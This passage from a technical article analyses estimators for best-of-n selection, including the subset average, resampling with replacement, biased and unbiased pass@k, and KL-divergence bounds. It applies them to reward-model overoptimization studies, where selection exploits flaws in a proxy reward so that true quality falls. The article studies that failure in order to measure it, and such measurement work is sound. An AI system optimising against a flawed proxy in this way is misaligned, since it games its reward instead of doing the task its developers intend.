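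Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, though there is no reason to accept any of it. With independent draws for each of 1,000 prompts like this one, it would shrink from 0.027 to less than 0.001.

The expected value of $s^2$ equals $\zeta_n - \operatorname{Var}(\hat G_n)$, which leads to another form of the result, given in *On Variance Estimation of Random Forests with Infinite-Order U-statistics* (2022):

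$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat G_{n,B}) = \left(1-\frac1B\right)\operatorname{Var}(\hat G_n) + \frac{\zeta_n}{B}.$$

A few random subsets can therefore be worse than disjoint blocks. If B = N/n, the last term alone matches the variance of blocks, and the overlap between the random subsets adds more. Resampling has lower variance than blocks only after enough draws. For uniform rewards and a pool of 64, keeping the added variance below 1% of the subset average's own variance takes about 3,900 draws at n = 2 and about 190 at n = 32.

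Statisticians study random subsets because most averages over all subsets have no shortcut. *Exponential finite sample bounds for incomplete U-statistics* (2022) gives the example of 10,000 observations taken five at a time, which makes about 10¹⁸ subsets. It proves that random subsets give an error bound of the same order as the full average once their number reaches the square of the sample size, or 100 million in this example. Best-of-n doesn't need random subsets, because sorting the pool reduces the full average to 9,996 weighted terms for n = 5 and N = 10,000.

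### The effective number of labels

Gold scores have errors of their own, for example when a human rater or a language-model judge would score the same answer differently on another day. Suppose these errors are independent, with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. They then add $\tau^2\sum_i w_i^2$ to the variance of the subset average. An equally weighted mean of m labels would have label noise of $\tau^2/m$, so the effective number of labels is

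$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The sum of squared weights is also the probability that two subsets, drawn independently from the pool, have the same winner. In the five-answer pool at n = 3, the sum is 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.46, which corresponds to 2.2 labels.

When N is much larger than n, the weight of rank i is approximately $(n/N)(i/N)^{n-1}$. Replacing the sum of squares by an integral gives

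$$\sum_i w_i^2 \approx \frac{n^2}{N}\int_0^1 u^{2n-2}\,du = \frac{n^2}{N(2n-1)}, \qquad m_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{N(2n-1)}{n^2}.$$

For large n there is a different approximation, which also holds when n is a sizeable fraction f = n/N of the pool. The top answer has weight f, and each step down the ranking multiplies the weight by about 1 − f. The squared weights then form a geometric series with the sum $f^2/(1-(1-f)^2) = f/(2-f)$. Hence

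$$m_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{2-f}{f} = \frac{2N}{n} - 1.$$

Disjoint blocks use N/n gold scores with equal weight, so they have N/n effective labels. The exact figures for a pool of 64 are:

| n | Disjoint blocks | Subset average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 32 | 47.6 |
| 4 | 16 | 27.3 |
| 8 | 8 | 14.2 |
| 16 | 4 | 6.8 |
| 32 | 2 | 3.0 |
| 64 | 1 | 1 |

With N = 64 gold labels on a prompt and n = 32, the best answer has half the weight, the next about a quarter and the one after that about an eighth. The estimate therefore has as much label noise as an average of about three labels. At n = N only one label counts, even in a pool as large as the 12,500 answers per prompt used by Coste and colleagues.

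Blocks do worse than the table suggests when n does not divide N. At n = 33, a pool of 64 answers holds one complete block and leaves 31 answers unused, so blocks provide one label, compared with 2.9 for the subset average.

The effective number accounts only for label noise. The variance from sampling these particular answers is separate and depends on the $\zeta_c$. If the gold reward is unrelated to the proxy, the gold rewards down the ranking are independent draws with a common variance, so the effective number determines the whole variance of the estimate. The advantage over blocks in a large pool is then (2n − 1)/n, which also tends to 2 but approaches it faster than in the uniform example. At n = 2 it is 1.5 instead of 1.25.

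### One pool for every n

The comparison so far has used a single n, but experimenters usually want a curve. Drawing fresh samples for R runs at every n from 1 to 64 takes 2,080R answers, which Nakano and colleagues object to as wasteful.

A single pool of 64R answers can be used for every n. By Hoeffding's upper bound, the variance of its subset average is at most $n\zeta_n/(64R)$, which is no more than $\zeta_n/R$, the variance of fresh sampling. The pool is therefore at least as precise at each n, with 32.5 times fewer answers. For R = 10, it needs 640 answers per prompt instead of 20,800. At n = 1, the subset average uses all 640 answers, while fresh sampling uses ten.

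Most of this saving comes from reusing the answers, so blocks cut from the same pool would share it. The subset average is also more precise than those blocks. The saving is smaller when one measures fewer values of n. For n = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, fresh sampling takes 127R answers, about twice the size of the pool. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the pooled approach to score trained models at several values of k, and it uses every sampled answer whenever it has more than k.

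Reuse does make the errors at different n depend on one another. For uniform rewards and a pool much larger than n and m, Hoeffding's results give the correlation between the estimates at n and m as

$$\frac{\sqrt{(2n+1)(2m+1)}}{n+m+1}.$$

The correlation between the estimates at n and m is 0.94 for n = 32 and m = 64, and 0.30 for n = 1 and m = 64. When the correlation is high, much of the error cancels in the difference between two nearby points, but a whole stretch of the curve can be too high or too low together.

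### Why no unbiased estimator does better

The subset average has the smallest variance of all estimators that are unbiased for every distribution of answers. Halmos proved the general result in *The Theory of Unbiased Estimation* (1946), and Hoeffding credits him with it.

Take any unbiased estimator T and apply it to the pool in each of the N! possible orders. The answers are independent draws from one model, so every order is equally likely and the average over orders has the same expectation as T. Its variance cannot be larger, since

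$$\operatorname{Var}(T) = \operatorname{Var}(\bar T) + \mathbb{E}\left[\text{variance of } T \text{ over the orders of the pool}\right],$$

where $\bar T$ is the average. The last term is the penalty for depending on an arbitrary order. For the four invented answers about bad words, the estimates from the three ways of forming disjoint pairs have a variance of 0.0139, which the subset average removes.

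The subset average is the only order-free unbiased estimator. Let D be the difference between two order-free unbiased estimators, so its expectation is zero for every distribution. Consider a model that can give only the answers $a_1,\dots,a_N$, with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_N$. The expectation of D is then a sum of terms, each a coefficient times a product of N of these probabilities, with repeats allowed. The product $p_1p_2\cdots p_N$ comes from the N! pools in which every answer occurs once, and because D does not depend on order, its coefficient is $N!\,D(a_1,\dots,a_N)$. The sum can be zero for every choice of probabilities only if each coefficient is zero, so D is zero for this pool. The other coefficients show the same for pools with repeated answers. The two estimators are therefore identical, and averaging any unbiased estimator over orders gives the subset average.

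The argument works only if the class of possible distributions is broad. Halmos required the class to include all discrete distributions, which suits language models because their answers are strings of text. Konijn's *On a theorem of Halmos concerning unbiased estimation of moments* mentions that Fraser later extended the result to classes of distributions that have a density. Right-or-wrong rewards allow far fewer distributions, each described by a single success rate, but the conclusion still holds. *Generalized Distributional Alignment Games for Unbiased Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the Lehmann–Scheffé theorem to prove that the corresponding estimator of a power $q^m$ of the success rate $q$ is the only one with minimum variance. The same result, applied to the failure rate, covers the usual pass@k formula.

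### What assumptions and bias can still gain

An experimenter who knows more about the distribution can find a more precise unbiased estimator than the subset average. Konijn shows that Halmos's uniqueness result fails if one considers only normal distributions. For a normal distribution, the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean is three times the squared variance, so one can estimate this average either from fourth powers or from the variance.

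Assuming a form for the reward distribution can make the estimate much more precise. Suppose again that the proxy is the gold reward, and that its values are known to be uniform between 0 and an unknown maximum. The best unbiased estimate of the best-of-2 reward is then (2/3)(N + 1)M/N, where M is the highest score in the pool of N. In a pool of 64, its variance is about one thirteenth of the subset average's. The same assumption also allows an unbiased estimate of the best-of-n reward for n > N, which is impossible without such assumptions.

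If the assumed distribution is wrong, the estimate has an error that more answers do not remove. Suppose the rewards are actually squares of uniform numbers between 0 and 1, so that low rewards are common. The true best-of-2 reward is 0.5, but the estimate from 64 answers averages 0.66, and a larger pool makes it slightly worse. Overoptimization shows up in the tails of reward-model scores, which is also where an assumed distribution is hardest to check.

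Halmos's theorem is also limited to unbiased estimators. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, studied the expected best result of n training runs with different settings, which is the same problem as best-of-n when the proxy is the gold reward. They simulated sets of 30 scores from a roughly normal distribution and compared the subset average with two biased estimators that give more weight to lower scores. The subset average had the highest variance of the three. The less biased of the other two, which corresponds to drawing with replacement, had the lowest mean squared error.

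They then took 100 real training runs for each of two text classifiers, a convolutional network and a simpler linear model. On the full data, all three estimators ranked the convolutional network first. With only 15 to 30 runs of each, the subset average wrongly ranked the linear model first more often than the biased estimators did. Dodge and colleagues recommend the estimator with the lowest mean squared error.

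Their test is a difficult case for the subset average because they set n equal to the number of runs, where the subset average is just the highest score, and compared one set of runs with another. Their advice is sound for one pool per model. Bias matters more in an average over many prompts, so the size of the bias needs to be checked before applying the advice there.

Shah and Li give an example that shows how much precision an estimator gains from assuming more about the errors, and how much it gains from accepting bias. A judge scores two equally good answers ten times each, with normal errors of variance $\sigma^2$. The quantity to estimate is the true score of the answer that would be selected using nine fresh scores of each. Shah and Li's general-purpose unbiased estimator has a mean squared error of about $0.169\sigma^2$. The best unbiased estimator for normal errors of known variance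 reduces this to $0.151\sigma^2$. Reporting the higher of the two average scores is biased, but its mean squared error is $0.1\sigma^2$. These figures are for equally good answers, and Shah and Li leave open which estimator is better when the answers differ.

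## Resampling with replacement: its random error and its bias

Gao and colleagues write that the subset average has lower variance and is more efficient than resampling with replacement, which they call the "naive estimator". Their comparison omits the bias of resampling with replacement. The same answer can be drawn more than once, in which case the winner is chosen from fewer than n different answers. The average therefore reflects weaker selection than best-of-n, and more repetitions do not remove this bias.

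The claim about variance does not always hold either, as the 2021 experiments by Dodge and colleagues showed.

### Three parts of the error

Let $\tilde G_{n,B}$ be the mean gold reward of the winners in B random draws of n answers with replacement. As B grows, it approaches a fixed value for the pool, the with-replacement average $\tilde G_n$. The mean squared error splits into

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\tilde G_{n,B}-G_n)^2\right] = \left(\mathbb{E}[\tilde G_n]-G_n\right)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\tilde G_n) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\tilde s^2]}{B},$$

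where $\tilde s^2$ is the variance of the winner's reward from draw to draw within one pool. The last two terms are the noise from the pool and from the random draws, as in resampling without replacement. The squared bias comes from repeated answers, and only a larger pool or a different estimator reduces it. Zhou, Mentch and Hooker (2019), in *V-statistics and Variance Estimation*, find the same split of the variance for large samples.

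In the five-answer pool at n = 3, the with-replacement average of the gold reward is 0.543, while the subset average is 0.52. The variance $\tilde s^2$ is 0.0724, so 100 draws add a standard error of 0.027. With 10,000 draws the standard error falls to 0.0027, but the gap of 0.023 between the two averages remains.

There is no need for random draws in the first place, because the with-replacement average has a formula of its own. Sort the pool by proxy reward from worst to best. All n draws land among the lowest i answers with probability $(i/N)^n$. The winner has rank i if they all land there but not all among the lowest i − 1, so its weight is

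$$v_i = \left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^n, \qquad \tilde G_n = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\, g(S_i).$$

Unlike the subset average, resampling with replacement gives some weight to every rank, because even the worst answer can be selected if all n draws return it. Tied answers again share the total weight of their ranks equally.

The formula removes the last term of the error and leaves the other two unchanged. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) makes this point about the expected best result of a series of training runs. Other researchers had recommended estimating that result with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples with replacement. The formula has the same error from the finite pool as the bootstrap, but none from resampling.

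### A mixture of weaker selections

The with-replacement average is a weighted mean of subset averages at n and below. Let D be the number of different answers among the n draws. The draws treat all members of the pool alike, so if D = d, every subset of d answers is equally likely to be the one drawn. The winner depends on which answers are in that subset and not on how often each came up. The expected reward of the winner, given D = d, is therefore the subset average $\hat G_d$, and averaging over d gives

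$$\tilde G_n = \sum_{d=1}^{\min(n,N)} \Pr(D=d)\,\hat G_d, \qquad \Pr(D=d) = \frac{S(n,d)}{N^n}\cdot\frac{N!}{(N-d)!}.$$

Here S(n, d), a Stirling number of the second kind, counts the ways to divide n draws into d non-empty groups. Each group then gets a different answer from the pool. Zhou and colleagues use a more general identity of this kind, in which the averaged function usually changes with d. Best-of-n is simpler because a second copy of an answer never changes which answer is best.

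Each answer in the pool escapes all n draws with probability $(1-1/N)^n$. The expected number of different answers is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = N\left(1-\left(1-\frac1N\right)^n\right).$$

For n = N this is about 63% of the pool unless N is small, because $(1-1/N)^N$ is close to 1/e, or 0.37. In a pool of 64, 64 draws contain 40.6 different answers on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5. An estimate labelled best-of-64 then measures roughly best-of-41. The average number of different answers for other values of n is:

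| n | Pool of 64 | Pool of 640 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| 16 | 14.3 | 15.8 |
| 32 | 25.3 | 31.2 |
| 64 | 40.6 | 60.9 |
| 128 | 55.5 | 116.1 |

The last row shows another danger of the with-replacement formula. Unlike the subset average, it still returns an estimate when n is larger than the pool. With a pool of 64, it gives estimates for n = 128 or n = 1,000, although it cannot describe selection from more than 64 different answers.

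When n is small relative to the pool size N, the average shortfall in distinct answers is close to n(n − 1)/(2N), the expected number of pairs of draws that return the same answer. Keeping the shortfall below 1% of n requires a pool of about 50n answers, or 3,200 for best-of-64.

RoyChowdhury and Lam (2026), in *Enhancing Statistical-Computational Balance in Uncertainty Quantification of Bagging*, bound the gap between the averages with and without replacement for every pool. Draws with no repeat form an ordinary random subset, so only draws with a repeat can make the averages differ. For rewards between 0 and 1, the gap is therefore at most the probability of a repeat, which is of order n²/N when n² is much smaller than N. The bound can be very loose. Eight draws from a pool of 64 contain a repeat 37% of the time, but for uniform rewards with the proxy as the gold reward, the bias is only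 −0.006. It is this small because a single repeat only turns best-of-8 into best-of-7.

### The five-answer pool again

The five-answer pool is small enough to check the identity by hand. At n = 2, the second draw repeats the first with probability 1/5. The gold estimate is then the pool's mean of 0.50, and otherwise it is the subset average for pairs, 0.57. The mixture is 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.57 = 0.556, and the weights $v_i$ give the same number. The weights and estimates for all n are:

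| n | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | Rank 5 | Gold | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.50 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.120 | 0.200 | 0.280 | 0.360 | 0.556 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.056 | 0.152 | 0.296 | 0.488 | 0.543 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.024 | 0.104 | 0.280 | 0.590 | 0.512 | 4.43 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.068 | 0.250 | 0.672 | 0.478 | 4.58 |

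At n = 5 the top answer has a weight of 0.67 instead of 1, because five draws with replacement miss it about a third of the time.

For every n above 1, the with-replacement estimate of the proxy reward is lower than the subset average. This happens in every pool whose proxy rewards are not all equal, because the subset average never falls as the subsets grow, and the with-replacement estimate is a weighted average of the subset averages at n and at smaller sizes. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, prove the same inequality by adding up the weights from the bottom rank and showing that, at every rank below the top, the running total is larger for the with-replacement estimate.

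The gold estimates have no fixed direction. The with-replacement average is slightly too low at n = 2 and too high from n = 3, and at n = 5 it gives 0.478 where the subset average gives 0.30. Taking expectations in the mixture identity shows what determines the sign:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde G_n]-G_n = \sum_{d} \Pr(D=d)\,\left(G_d(x)-G_n(x)\right).$$

The bias is negative if weaker selection gives a lower gold reward, and positive if weaker selection gives a higher one.

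### The biased pass@k formula

For right-or-wrong rewards, with the same check used for selection and scoring, k draws with replacement all miss the c correct answers with probability $(1-c/N)^k$. The with-replacement average is therefore

$$1-\left(1-\frac{c}{N}\right)^k,$$

the shortcut that people often use for pass@k. With one correct answer in a pool of ten and k = 5, it gives 0.41. The subset average gives 0.50, since half of all sets of five contain the correct answer.

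A model that is right exactly 10% of the time has a pass@5 of 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41, but the shortcut that gives this figure is biased because it uses the success rate in a pool, which is only an estimate of the true rate. If the true rate is 10%, about 35% of pools of ten contain no correct answer, and the shortcut gives 0 for those. It gives 0.67 for a pool with two correct answers. The curve $1-(1-q)^k$ flattens as the success rate q rises, so overestimating q raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. Over all pools of ten, the shortcut averages 0.35. The subset average gives 0 for a pool with no correct answers and 0.78 for a pool with two, and its mean over all pools is 0.41.

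The bias depends on the size of the pool. For the same model, the shortcut averages 0.384 with 25 answers per problem and 0.403 with 100, so a team that samples more answers gets a higher score on average even if its model is no better. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes this problem and reports that some bias remains even when the pool has more than five times k answers. The paper also interprets the shortcut as drawing k answers with replacement, and says that the unbiased formula may have slightly higher variance in small pools. *HLS-Eval* (2025), a benchmark for hardware design, uses the unbiased formula instead.

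### The case for the biased average

The strongest evidence for the with-replacement average comes from an exchange about how to report hyperparameter searches. In these searches, researchers train a model many times with different settings and keep the best run.

In *Show Your Work*, Dodge and colleagues proposed plotting this expected best score against n, and they computed it with the with-replacement average. They illustrated the method with 50 training runs each of logistic regression and a convolutional network on a sentiment classification task. Logistic regression had the better expected result with fewer than about ten runs and the convolutional network did with more, so which model is better can depend on n.

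Tang and colleagues objected that the estimator is biased downwards and proposed the subset average instead. They also noticed that the original paper's printed formula mistakenly uses only the first n scores, although the released code uses all N. With the printed formula, each point on the curve would have been resampled from a pool of only n scores, so the loss of more than a third of the answers would have affected every point at large n, not just the end of the curve.

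To test the estimator against a known truth, they fitted smooth distributions to the scores of real training runs and drew simulated pools from them. One comparison was between two document classifiers, a simple multilayer perceptron and an LSTM (a type of recurrent network). The LSTM was harder to tune but reached higher scores after enough runs. With pools of 25, the average estimate ranked the perceptron higher from n = 20 to n = 25, although the LSTM was truly better in that range. The mixture identity explains this mistake, because the estimate at n = 25 from a pool of 25 describes roughly the best of 16 runs, and the perceptron is apparently still ahead with that few runs.

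Their other test is less convincing. They counted how often the estimate fell below the true value and treated 50% as the sign of an unbiased estimator. But an unbiased estimator only has to equal the true value on average. For example, the highest of 64 exponentially distributed scores is an unbiased estimate of its own expected value, and it falls below that value 57% of the time.

Dodge and colleagues replied in 2021 by comparing variance and mean squared error as well as bias. They derived the subset average by counting unordered sets of draws without repeats, and the with-replacement average by counting ordered sequences with repeats. They added a third estimator, which counts unordered collections with repeats and treats each as equally likely. It gives even more weight to low scores than the with-replacement average does, and they proved that its bias is at least as large.

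The scores in their simulation had a mean of about 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.07. They computed the true expected maximum for every n up to 30, using 50,000 samples per n, and then applied the three estimators to 10,000 pools. The third estimator had the lowest variance and the largest bias. The with-replacement average fell between the other two in both variance and bias, and it had the lowest mean squared error. All the differences grew with n.

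The ranking test compared the convolutional network with the linear model on 50,000 pools of each size, drawn from the real runs. The subset average wrongly ranked the linear model first more often than any other estimator did, which also counted in favour of the with-replacement average.

### Where the lower variance comes from

This test could not show the harm in measuring the wrong n, because the convolutional network led at every n on the full data. With n = N = 30, the with-replacement average describes roughly the best of 19 and the third estimator roughly the best of 15, while the subset average estimates the best of 30, which is harder. If the two models' curves had crossed between 19 and 30, as in the example from Tang and colleagues, the first two estimators' lower variance would have made their wrong ranking more consistent.

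An example with exact numbers shows how much of the variance reduction comes from weaker selection. Suppose that the proxy is the gold reward and that scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, which has a long upper tail. The gaps between neighbouring scores, counted from the top, are then independent, and the k-th gap has mean 1/k and variance 1/k². If $c_k$ is the probability that the winner is among the top k answers, any of these estimators has mean $\sum_k c_k/k$ and variance $\sum_k c_k^2/k^2$. For a pool of 64 and a target of best-of-64, this gives:

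| Estimate | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subset average at n = 64 | 0 | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| With-replacement average at n = 64 | −0.45 | 0.96 | 1.16 |
| Subset average at n = 41 | −0.44 | 0.97 | 1.16 |

The with-replacement average reduces the mean squared error by 29%, which agrees with the finding of Dodge and colleagues. The subset average at n = 41 does equally well, so sampling with replacement does not make better use of the pool. It estimates an easier quantity, and the subset average at n = 41, labelled best-of-41, estimates that same quantity without bias.

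Weaker selection does not always have lower variance. With uniform rewards between 0 and 1, the best of 41 varies more than the best of 64, which is nearly always close to 1. In a pool of 64 at n = 64, the with-replacement average therefore has 13% more variance than the subset average and, once the bias is included, 46% more mean squared error, so it is less accurate even for a single pool.

Gao and colleagues do not say how many draws the naive estimator would make, but these examples show when their comparison is right about variance. For exponential scores with n = N = 64, the variance of resampling with B draws is about 0.96 + 0.67/B. With two draws it is 1.29, already below the subset average's 1.63. With the same n and a pool of 640, the variance of the with-replacement average is only about 5% below that of the subset average, and resampling needs roughly 200 draws to have the lower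 variance. For uniform rewards with n = N = 64, no number of draws gives resampling the lower variance. The subset average is always more efficient than random draws because it needs none, but the formula for $\tilde G_n$ has the same advantage. The better reason to prefer the subset average is that resampling is biased.

### When the trade is worth making

Averaging over prompts reduces the variance but not the bias, so which estimator is better usually depends on the number of prompts. For the exponential scores in the table, and similar prompts with independent errors, the with-replacement average has the lower mean squared error for up to three prompts, and the subset average does for four or more. With 1,000 prompts, the typical error is 0.04 for the subset average and 0.45 for the with-replacement average.

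Sampling more answers per prompt does not move this threshold much. With a pool of 640 and n = 64, the bias is only −0.05, but the difference in variance has also shrunk, and the two methods are still equally accurate at about three prompts. The pass@5 example with ten answers and a success rate of 10% gives a similar result. The biased formula has a lower mean squared error on a single problem (0.086 versus 0.107), but the unbiased formula is better with seven or more such problems. On a real benchmark, success rates differ between problems, but the bias of the biased formula is never positive, so the biases on different problems cannot cancel.

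Accepting bias for lower variance can therefore make sense in a hyperparameter search, where there is one pool per model and another training run is expensive. It is easier to justify when the aim is to rank two models and there is good reason to think one leads at every n. If the two models' scores have a similar spread, their biases are also similar and largely cancel in the difference. This can fail when one model depends more on its few best runs, as in the LSTM example. Even in a favourable case, the subset average at a smaller n reduces variance by about the same amount, and the experimenter can choose that n openly instead of letting the pool size determine it.

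### From a maximum to the gold reward

The results of Dodge and colleagues and of Tang and colleagues all concern an expected maximum, for which the bias is never positive, so the estimate is never too high on average. But the gold reward of the sample that the proxy scores highest can fall as n grows, and then the bias makes the estimate too high.

In the earlier example, one answer in a hundred exploits a flaw in the proxy and so gets the highest proxy reward. If these answers have a gold reward of 0 and all others have 1, the true best-of-100 reward is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37. With a pool of 100 answers, the subset average also has an expected value of 0.37, but the with-replacement average has an expected value of 0.53. It underestimates the harm because its 100 draws contain only about 63 different answers and so miss the exploit more often.

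The with-replacement average still has the lower mean squared error for a single pool here, 0.17 compared with 0.23, because the subset average at n = N is always 0 or 1. With four or more such prompts, the subset average is again better. But experiments on overoptimization usually test whether the gold reward falls under strong selection. For that purpose, a bias towards the result of weaker selection is more harmful than random noise of the same size.

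Resampling with replacement reduces the variance of a gold estimate without bias in one case, when the gold reward is unrelated to the proxy. $G_n(x)$ is then the same for every n, so describing a smaller n adds no bias. For a pool of 64 at n = 64, the with-replacement average has 2.1 effective labels, and the subset average has one. The plain mean of the pool would have 64, but the experimenter would need to know already that selection doesn't affect the gold reward to use it.

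## What the estimator does to measured curves of gold and proxy reward

Experiments on best-of-n usually plot the average proxy and gold rewards against the strength of selection. Readers use the graph to find where the gold reward peaks, how far it then falls, and how large the gap between the two curves becomes. Resampling with replacement distorts all three measurements. The subset average avoids this distortion, but its accuracy is still limited by the quality of the gold scores it averages.

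### WebGPT's validation model

In 2021, Nakano and colleagues computed the subset average from the scores of their validation model, which had 175 billion parameters. To check the result, they compared it with people's choices between a best-of-n answer and a single answer.

The prediction was good up to n = 64, the largest n tested. At n = 64, the 68% preference for the selected answer corresponds to a lead of ln(0.68/0.32), or about 0.75 points, on the reward model's scale. The validation model predicted preferences well only when the answering model had not been trained against the reward model by reinforcement learning.

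Nakano and colleagues expected the prediction to become too high at much larger n because the validation model would be overoptimized. This can happen even though selection never uses the validation scores, because both reward models learned from the same pool of human comparisons and probably share some mistakes. An answer that wins because of a shared mistake also gets too high a validation score.

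### KL divergence as the horizontal axis

Later papers usually plot reward against the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead of n. It measures how far selection has moved the distribution of answers away from the original model's. If the model gives answer y with probability π(y), and best-of-n returns it with probability πₙ(y), the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_y \pi_n(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi_n(y)}{\pi(y)}.$$

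The ratio is the factor by which selection makes an answer more likely, and the divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the answers users see. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero at n = 1.

For best-of-n, papers usually compute it from the formula

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 3.17 for n = 64, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Once n is large, each doubling adds about 0.69 nats.

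The formula is often presented as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that it is only an upper bound. The way they describe sampling also leads to a short proof. Give every possible answer a segment of the line from 0 to 1, with a length equal to its probability, and arrange the segments in order of proxy reward. Sampling an answer is then the same as picking a random point u on the line and returning the answer whose segment contains it. Best-of-n picks n points and keeps the highest, which has the density $n u^{n-1}$. For the points themselves, the divergence is

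$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\,\ln\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Users see only the answers, so the relevant divergence is between the answer distributions. Selection multiplies an answer's probability by the average of $r = n u^{n-1}$ over its segment. Since $r\ln r$ is a convex function, replacing $r$ by its average within each segment cannot increase the integral of $r\ln r$. The divergence between the answer distributions is therefore at most the value given by the formula, and the two are close when all the segments are very short.

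Repeated answers make the bound loose. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, and one has a higher reward. Best-of-64 almost always returns the better answer, making it about twice as likely as in a single sample. The true divergence is therefore close to ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 3.17. As n grows, the true value stays below ln 2 while the formula's value rises without limit.

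Tied scores have the same effect. Beirami and colleagues assume that no two different answers have the same reward, but the argument above still works if tied answers share one long segment and best-of-n chooses among them at random. The divergence therefore cannot exceed ln(1/q) for a right-or-wrong proxy, where q is the model's success rate, and it is zero for every n if a judge gives every answer the same score.

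Beirami and colleagues also show that the formula exceeds the true value by at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two independent answers are identical. For n = 64, this bound guarantees an error below 0.01 nats if that probability is less than about one in 800,000. Long, varied answers will often meet this condition, but short factual ones do not. In their test with the language model Gemma 9B, the formula was already well above the true value for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" at n = 20.

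They propose a better estimate that uses ε, the probability the model gives to the winning answer. The estimate is close to the formula when ε is much smaller than 1/n, and close to ln(1/ε) when ε is much larger than 1/n. They conjecture, but have not proved, that its average never falls below the true divergence. Tens of thousands of random numerical tests agree with the conjecture.

The error matters little in a graph that shows only best-of-n, because the formula always increases with n and the points keep their order. It matters more in comparisons with reinforcement learning, whose divergence has to be measured. The formula can put best-of-n too far to the right, so the method achieves its reward at the plotted divergence or a smaller one. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimize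 it. The true difference must be at least as large as their graphs show. They concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods, and the two methods looked much more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward.

### A formula for the gold curve

In 2022, Gao and colleagues studied much stronger selection, using a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They generated 100,000 comparisons, keeping a tenth for validation. For each one, a model answered the same prompt twice, and the answer with the higher gold reward was always labeled the better one. They shifted the scores so that the original model's average was zero, and scaled the gold rewards to have variance 1.

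With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the average gold reward under best-of-n closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

The coefficient α is the initial slope, and β determines how quickly the curve bends down. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). A caption in the paper mistakenly gives the peak's position, α/(2β), as the predicted maximum gold score.

The strongest evidence for the formula is that it predicted a new part of the curve well. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and only then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which rose almost in a straight line with d but curved slightly.

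The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so one can predict the peak for a new size from the sizes already measured. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. An answering model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same.

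Gao and colleagues also show why a growing gap is not enough to prove that selection does harm. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward X plus independent noise Z, and both are normally distributed. If the proxy reward rises by one point, the expected gold reward rises by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

points. The gold reward falls further and further behind, but it never goes down. They attribute the actual fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data without being better at extreme lengths.

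The smooth curve appears only in averages over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the selected answer was "A sponge" at n = 10 (gold reward 0.48), an answer about a tornado at n = 100 (−0.34), and an answer about a pothole at n = 30,000 (0.55). The gold model scored the pothole answer above the correct answer, "A sponge", so its ranking is wrong here.

### Selecting with several reward models

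Coste and colleagues used the same estimator in 2023 to test whether combining several proxies prevents overoptimization. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the lowest of the five, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement among the scores. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters. In some experiments they reversed a quarter of the training labels, because human raters often disagree at about that rate.

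With proxies of 44 million parameters, all three rules improved the final gold reward by about 30% over a single reward model, and by about 75% when the labels were noisy. With noisy labels, the gold reward still fell under strong selection by the mean, but not under the other two rules, even at n = 12,500 (about 8.4 nats). Ensembles of four and five performed similarly, but ensembles of three were noticeably worse.

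The subset average suits this kind of comparison because a new rule only reorders the pool. Every rule uses the same answers and gold scores, so differences between the curves do not come from different samples. The result still covers only the tested range of n, and the gold reward might fall at some larger n.

### How replacement distorts the curves

The with-replacement average includes selections from fewer than n different answers, so the measured curve is close to the true curve stretched to the right. Each point has roughly the correct height for the number of different answers drawn but is plotted at the larger number n.

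For n = 64 and a pool of 64, the formula places the point at 3.17 nats. But the 64 draws contain only about 41 different answers, and selecting the best of 41 corresponds to about 2.7 nats. When n equals the pool size, the error is close to 0.46 nats for any large pool, so a pool of 12,500 is no more accurate at n = 12,500.

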